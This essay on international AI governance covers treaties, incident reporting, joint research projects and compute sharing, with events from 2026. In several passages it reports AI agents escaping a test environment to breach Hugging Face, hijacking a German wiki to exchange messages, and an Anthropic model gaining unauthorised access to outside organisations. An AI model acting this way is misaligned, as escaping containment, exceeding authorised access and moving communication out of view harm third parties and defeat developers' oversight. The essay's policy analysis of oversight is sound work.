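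Whitfield had already suggested such a convention for AI, with a first protocol of enforceable rules and an authority to inspect military AI in particular. Villalobos and Maas are more cautious about the order of steps, and recommend a hybrid that is wide in scope but already contains specific obligations, and ways to carry them out, on the issues where states agree. They consider this imperfect but possibly the most workable option, compared with a separate treaty for each problem.

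The main danger of the method is that states sign the general part and never write the rest. The hybrid addresses this danger, but it works only if states already agree on something specific. Reporting serious incidents and testing models in comparable ways look like the best candidates, since both came up repeatedly in the diplomacy of autumn 2026.

### What governments have built

A framework convention on AI already exists, though not a global one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China has not signed. Signing commits a state to little until it ratifies, and the convention needed only five ratifications to take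 effect, including at least three from Council members.

The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose its own measures. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption is awkward because the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. States report to one another on what they have done, without outside inspection.

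Governments have also formed a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. It began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, and members can do so only if their own laws allow it.

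No international body has the right to inspect AI laboratories or data centres. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI decided not to recommend an agency yet, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Pressure for stronger measures rose quickly after the Hugging Face incident. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that one candidate to lead the UN wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons.

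On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The proposal comes closer to an IAEA for AI than anything governments had built, although agreeing to explore an institution would not commit states to creating one, and "enable verification" could mean much less than inspection.

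President Trump responded the next day by rejecting any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a Future of Life Institute statement. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump's own approach that month was an agreement with technology executives that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

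In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the signatories set no penalty for breaking a promise and left oversight to national authorities.

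Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply the rules alone. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him asking states to "begin discussions", and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. That is very fast by IAEA standards, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

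Some of the most practical ideas at Bridgetown concerned markets. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris text, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency as a condition of sale, allAfrica reported. Both ideas resemble the trade enforcement that Trager and colleagues proposed, and neither needs American or Chinese consent to begin. The EU's market is large enough to impose such terms alone, though Barbados's is not.

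China's position is less clear. Xinhua, its state news agency, reported Guterres's one-year target without comment from Beijing. China has put its own diplomatic effort into WAICO, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two powers as moving further apart that summer. Beijing can support a UN framework without giving up much while Washington opposes it, so an offer to let foreign experts examine a Chinese frontier model would be a better test of its intentions.

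## Emergency response, joint research and shared benefits

Even strict inspections would miss some dangerous systems, and they wouldn't help countries that have no advanced AI. The other three models in the LawAI review cover accidents, joint international research, and sharing what AI produces.

### Early warning and its precedents

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking collapse, to look for weaknesses that could spread from one country's banks to another's, before they cause a crisis. It has no legal power, but it publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and its members agree to make those banks hold more capital and plan for their own closure. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had such a plan but arranged a sale to a rival bank instead.

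After assessing a disease outbreak, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency and recommend measures, but governments can ignore the recommendations. The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little until March.

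The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the explosion at Chernobyl in April of that year. The Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to immediately notify the IAEA and the countries at risk if an accident there could send significant radiation across a border.

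Maas and Villalobos suggested the WHO and Chernobyl precedents themselves, because nobody had applied them to AI. The few proposals in the LawAI review include Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from moving where the rules are weakest, and possibly block uploads of highly dangerous open models. Pauwels proposed a Global Foresight Observatory to help governments and others prepare for new technologies. Gutierrez suggested copying Interpol's "red notices" to warn the world about a particular AI system.

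Maas and Villalobos doubt that an international response could come fast enough. Once a dangerous system is in use, governments would have to communicate, agree on countermeasures and carry them out before it did serious harm.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and how

When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law that could have required one.

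Three American states require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the breach arguably did not qualify. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official from California's emergency office told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local.

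This test is badly designed because a developer may need a long investigation to establish whether its model deceived anyone, and the purpose of a report is to let the authorities start asking questions. The WHO's questions work better because a government can answer them early, and two yes answers are enough to require a report. For AI, the questions could be whether the behaviour was unexpected and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The breach would have met both conditions on the first day.

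The European Union came closest to a working duty to report incidents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and OpenAI did tell the office about the breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not put on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the legal news service MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

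The AI Office also lacked enforcement powers at the time. It gained them on 2 August, with a 36-person unit, according to The Next Web. In October it sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

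No international body had a right to hear about any of this. An earlier episode, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, makes a stronger case for creating such a right than the attack on Hugging Face, where both the agents' developer and the target were American. Under a treaty like the 1986 convention, the US government would have had to tell Germany about the wiki. Instead OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, whose spokesman would not give the date of filing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

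The summer's events support the doubt about speed, since Hugging Face had contained the attack before any authority could have acted. But a warning might have helped. The wiki takeover happened in May, weeks before the breach became public, and OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. If OpenAI understood what it had detected, a duty to report near misses might have alerted other companies.

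Notification alone would not establish what went wrong or who was at fault. Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission, but the company limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to judge its safeguards or its response. Aviation has a better arrangement under ICAO's rules, which require the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation and allow the countries that registered and built the aircraft to take part. The UN Scientific Panel, which published a brief on the breach in September, has no comparable power to demand evidence. A more modest step is already possible because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU governments that sign a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this channel.

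### Three projects called a "CERN for AI"

Proposals for joint research have a vocabulary problem similar to that of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", because people use CERN's name for projects with opposite aims.

Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wants an open public laboratory where partners share data and knowledge freely. The open-source group LAION similarly proposed a supercomputing centre for the United States and its allies, with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and oversight by democratically elected institutions. Both want to enable public researchers to build what only large companies can now afford.

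A shared safety project has a narrower purpose. Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would include companies and civil society as well as governments, unlike CERN. De Neufville and Baum suggested a clearinghouse for research. They argued that each company or country does too little basic and safety research because everyone shares the benefits.

Daniel Dewey and Andrea Miotti would go much further and give one international project a monopoly on dangerous AI development. Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium" would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release a breakthrough only after showing it was safe. Everyone else would have to stay below a fixed limit on computing power.

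CERN's record best supports the open laboratory model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members pay roughly in proportion to national income for machines that few of them could have afforded alone. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. In 1993 it gave away the software behind the World Wide Web.

That record is no guide for anyone who wants secrecy or a monopoly, because CERN has never had to keep a dangerous discovery from leaking and has never tried to stop others from building accelerators. The American laboratory Fermilab competed with it to find the Higgs boson until 2011. Particle physics is also easier to share than AI, because no member loses a market when CERN publishes. CERN is slow by the standards of AI. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and the machine started up in 2008, while AI chips become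 outdated in a few years.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a better precedent for bringing rivals together, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. Each builds components at home so that its industry learns the technology. This helps keep them in the project but makes the work harder to coordinate, and in 2024 ITER postponed the start of its research to 2034.

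### The Baruch Plan

The precedent for a monopoly is the failed plan for an international Atomic Development Authority, which an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in March 1946. The authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The plan's advantage over inspection was that any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess why a country had built one.

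Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN that June, with penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto. Neither side compromised, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

An AI monopoly would lead to the same argument about who goes first. If the leading country stopped its companies before the controls worked, its rival could overtake it, and if it carried on, the rival would have little reason to stop. Dewey admits that his proposal may be politically intractable. A shared fear of losing control of AI might move both governments in a way that fear of each other's bombs did not, but they would have to agree on how serious the danger is, and so far they have not. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing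 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list a joint "megaproject" among the options for governments and the concentration of power among the risks of controlling computing power.

### Objections to joint research and what governments have funded

Ho and colleagues worry that a joint safety project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where their advice may matter most. Short secondments would reduce this loss. Leaks are harder to prevent, because researchers from many countries would need access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues suggest dividing up information, restricting access to models and reviewing work internally before release. These precautions are sensible for a safety project but would defeat the purpose of Slusallek's laboratory, so one institution could not easily serve as both.

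Kaushik and Korda object that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while researchers disagree about what AI safety means. This is a good argument against one giant programme under a single director, but it is less persuasive against shared facilities. At CERN, two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the same accelerator and checked each other's evidence for the Higgs boson. Safety researchers who disagree could share computing power in the same way.

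Governments have mainly paid for computing power.

| Project | Announced | Money at launch | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each | February 2025 | Target of €20 billion, public and private | LAION's supercomputing centre |
| Current AI, a partnership that France and others launched for public-interest AI | February 2025 | $400 million in initial commitments | Slusallek's open laboratory |
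| Alignment Project, research grants from Britain and its partners | July 2025 | £15 million | A shared safety project |
| RAISE, an EU network for AI in science | November 2025 | €107 million for a pilot | Charlotte Stix's network of European laboratories around a central office |

The European Commission compared the gigafactories to CERN. They match LAION's proposal in size, but they are partly commercial, and buying chips together does not give Europe a common research programme. RAISE is more like a scientific institution, but it is small compared with CERN, whose members together pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

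The Alignment Project's initial funding was less than a thousandth of the gigafactory target. The comparison is a little unfair, since grants for researchers cost less than data centres, but experiments on frontier models also need a lot of computing power. No government has funded a monopoly like the one Miotti proposed.

### Access on conditions

Gavi, the vaccine partnership, tries to get vaccines to as many children in poor countries as it can. But when a technology could also do harm, the body that distributes it may want to attach conditions.

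The IAEA's fuel bank does this for nuclear power. The bank, in Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the core of one large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A country can buy from the bank if its usual supply fails and it cannot find another, as long as it accepts IAEA safeguards and the agency has found no diversion of material. The bank removes one of the more credible reasons a country can give for building an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs.

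The comparison with AI fails if the body hands over a model. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can refuse the next delivery, but a country with a copy of a model can keep using it. Computing power is closer to uranium because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a supplier can deny users physical chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. An international body could therefore let countries use chips or models in data centres that it ran, and cut off any country that broke the rules. Countries that accepted this arrangement would depend on the body's goodwill, which some of them would understandably resent.

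Stafford and Trager see access as something to trade. In their analysis, a country far behind in a race has little hope of winning, so it should accept a share of the technology in return for dropping out. The leader keeps its lead and faces less pressure to cut corners. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The leader could instead share the wealth that AI produces.

The size of the offer needed to stop a laggard from racing depends on how far behind it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the laggard, that it has a 5% chance of winning, and that racing costs it 3. Racing is then worth 2 on average, so the laggard would do much better to accept an offer worth 10. If its chance rises to 50%, racing is worth 47, and the leader would have to give away almost half the prize. China looks much more like this second laggard. The bargain would suit countries that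 are far behind, but most of them were never going to race. It could still persuade them to join a wider set of rules, which Ho and colleagues saw as one advantage of their own proposed access body.

Sharing can also help someone build a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Ho and colleagues fear that an AI access scheme could spread dangerous capabilities without helping the people it was meant for. The danger depends on what the scheme shares. Access to ordinary models adds little risk, because anyone can already download many of them. Poorer countries more often lack the chips, electricity and trained staff to use them well.

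Veale and others accuse many "AI for Good" projects of a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite people from poorer countries without providing the money or reforms they would need to influence the result. Maas and Villalobos expect critics to say the same of benefit-sharing bodies. A fair test is whether recipients can vote on the budget and the conditions of access. The US National Security Commission on AI's proposal for an International Digital Democracy Initiative does poorly on this test, because the United States and its allies would coordinate the aid and promote AI that fits their own values.

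### Pledges and payments

In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments had proposed a $60 billion fund for their continent that would combine public, private and charitable money. Both figures were fundraising targets.

Participants at the Bridgetown summit in November proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to guarantee every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, companies and charities would contribute to the pools, and the summit's closing text included a call for all three to invest more. Xinhua's account includes no donor, sum or opening date. WAICO's offers of training could complement the pools, since a country without engineers could make little use of the chips.

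Payments to international funds can fall far behind promises. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when a new president stopped the payments in 2017. COVAX, the global scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had money but struggled to get supplies because rich countries had bought most of the early doses. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but only reached its first billion in January 2022. A regional pool would have to compete with the largest technology companies for chips, so a reserved share of production might be worth more to it than another pledge of cash.

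Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". That is hard to reconcile with access that an international body can withdraw. The pools could avoid most of the conflict by attaching few conditions to basic computing power and strict ones to the most capable models. Their members would still have to decide who sets the limit between the two, and the countries that supply the chips will expect a say.
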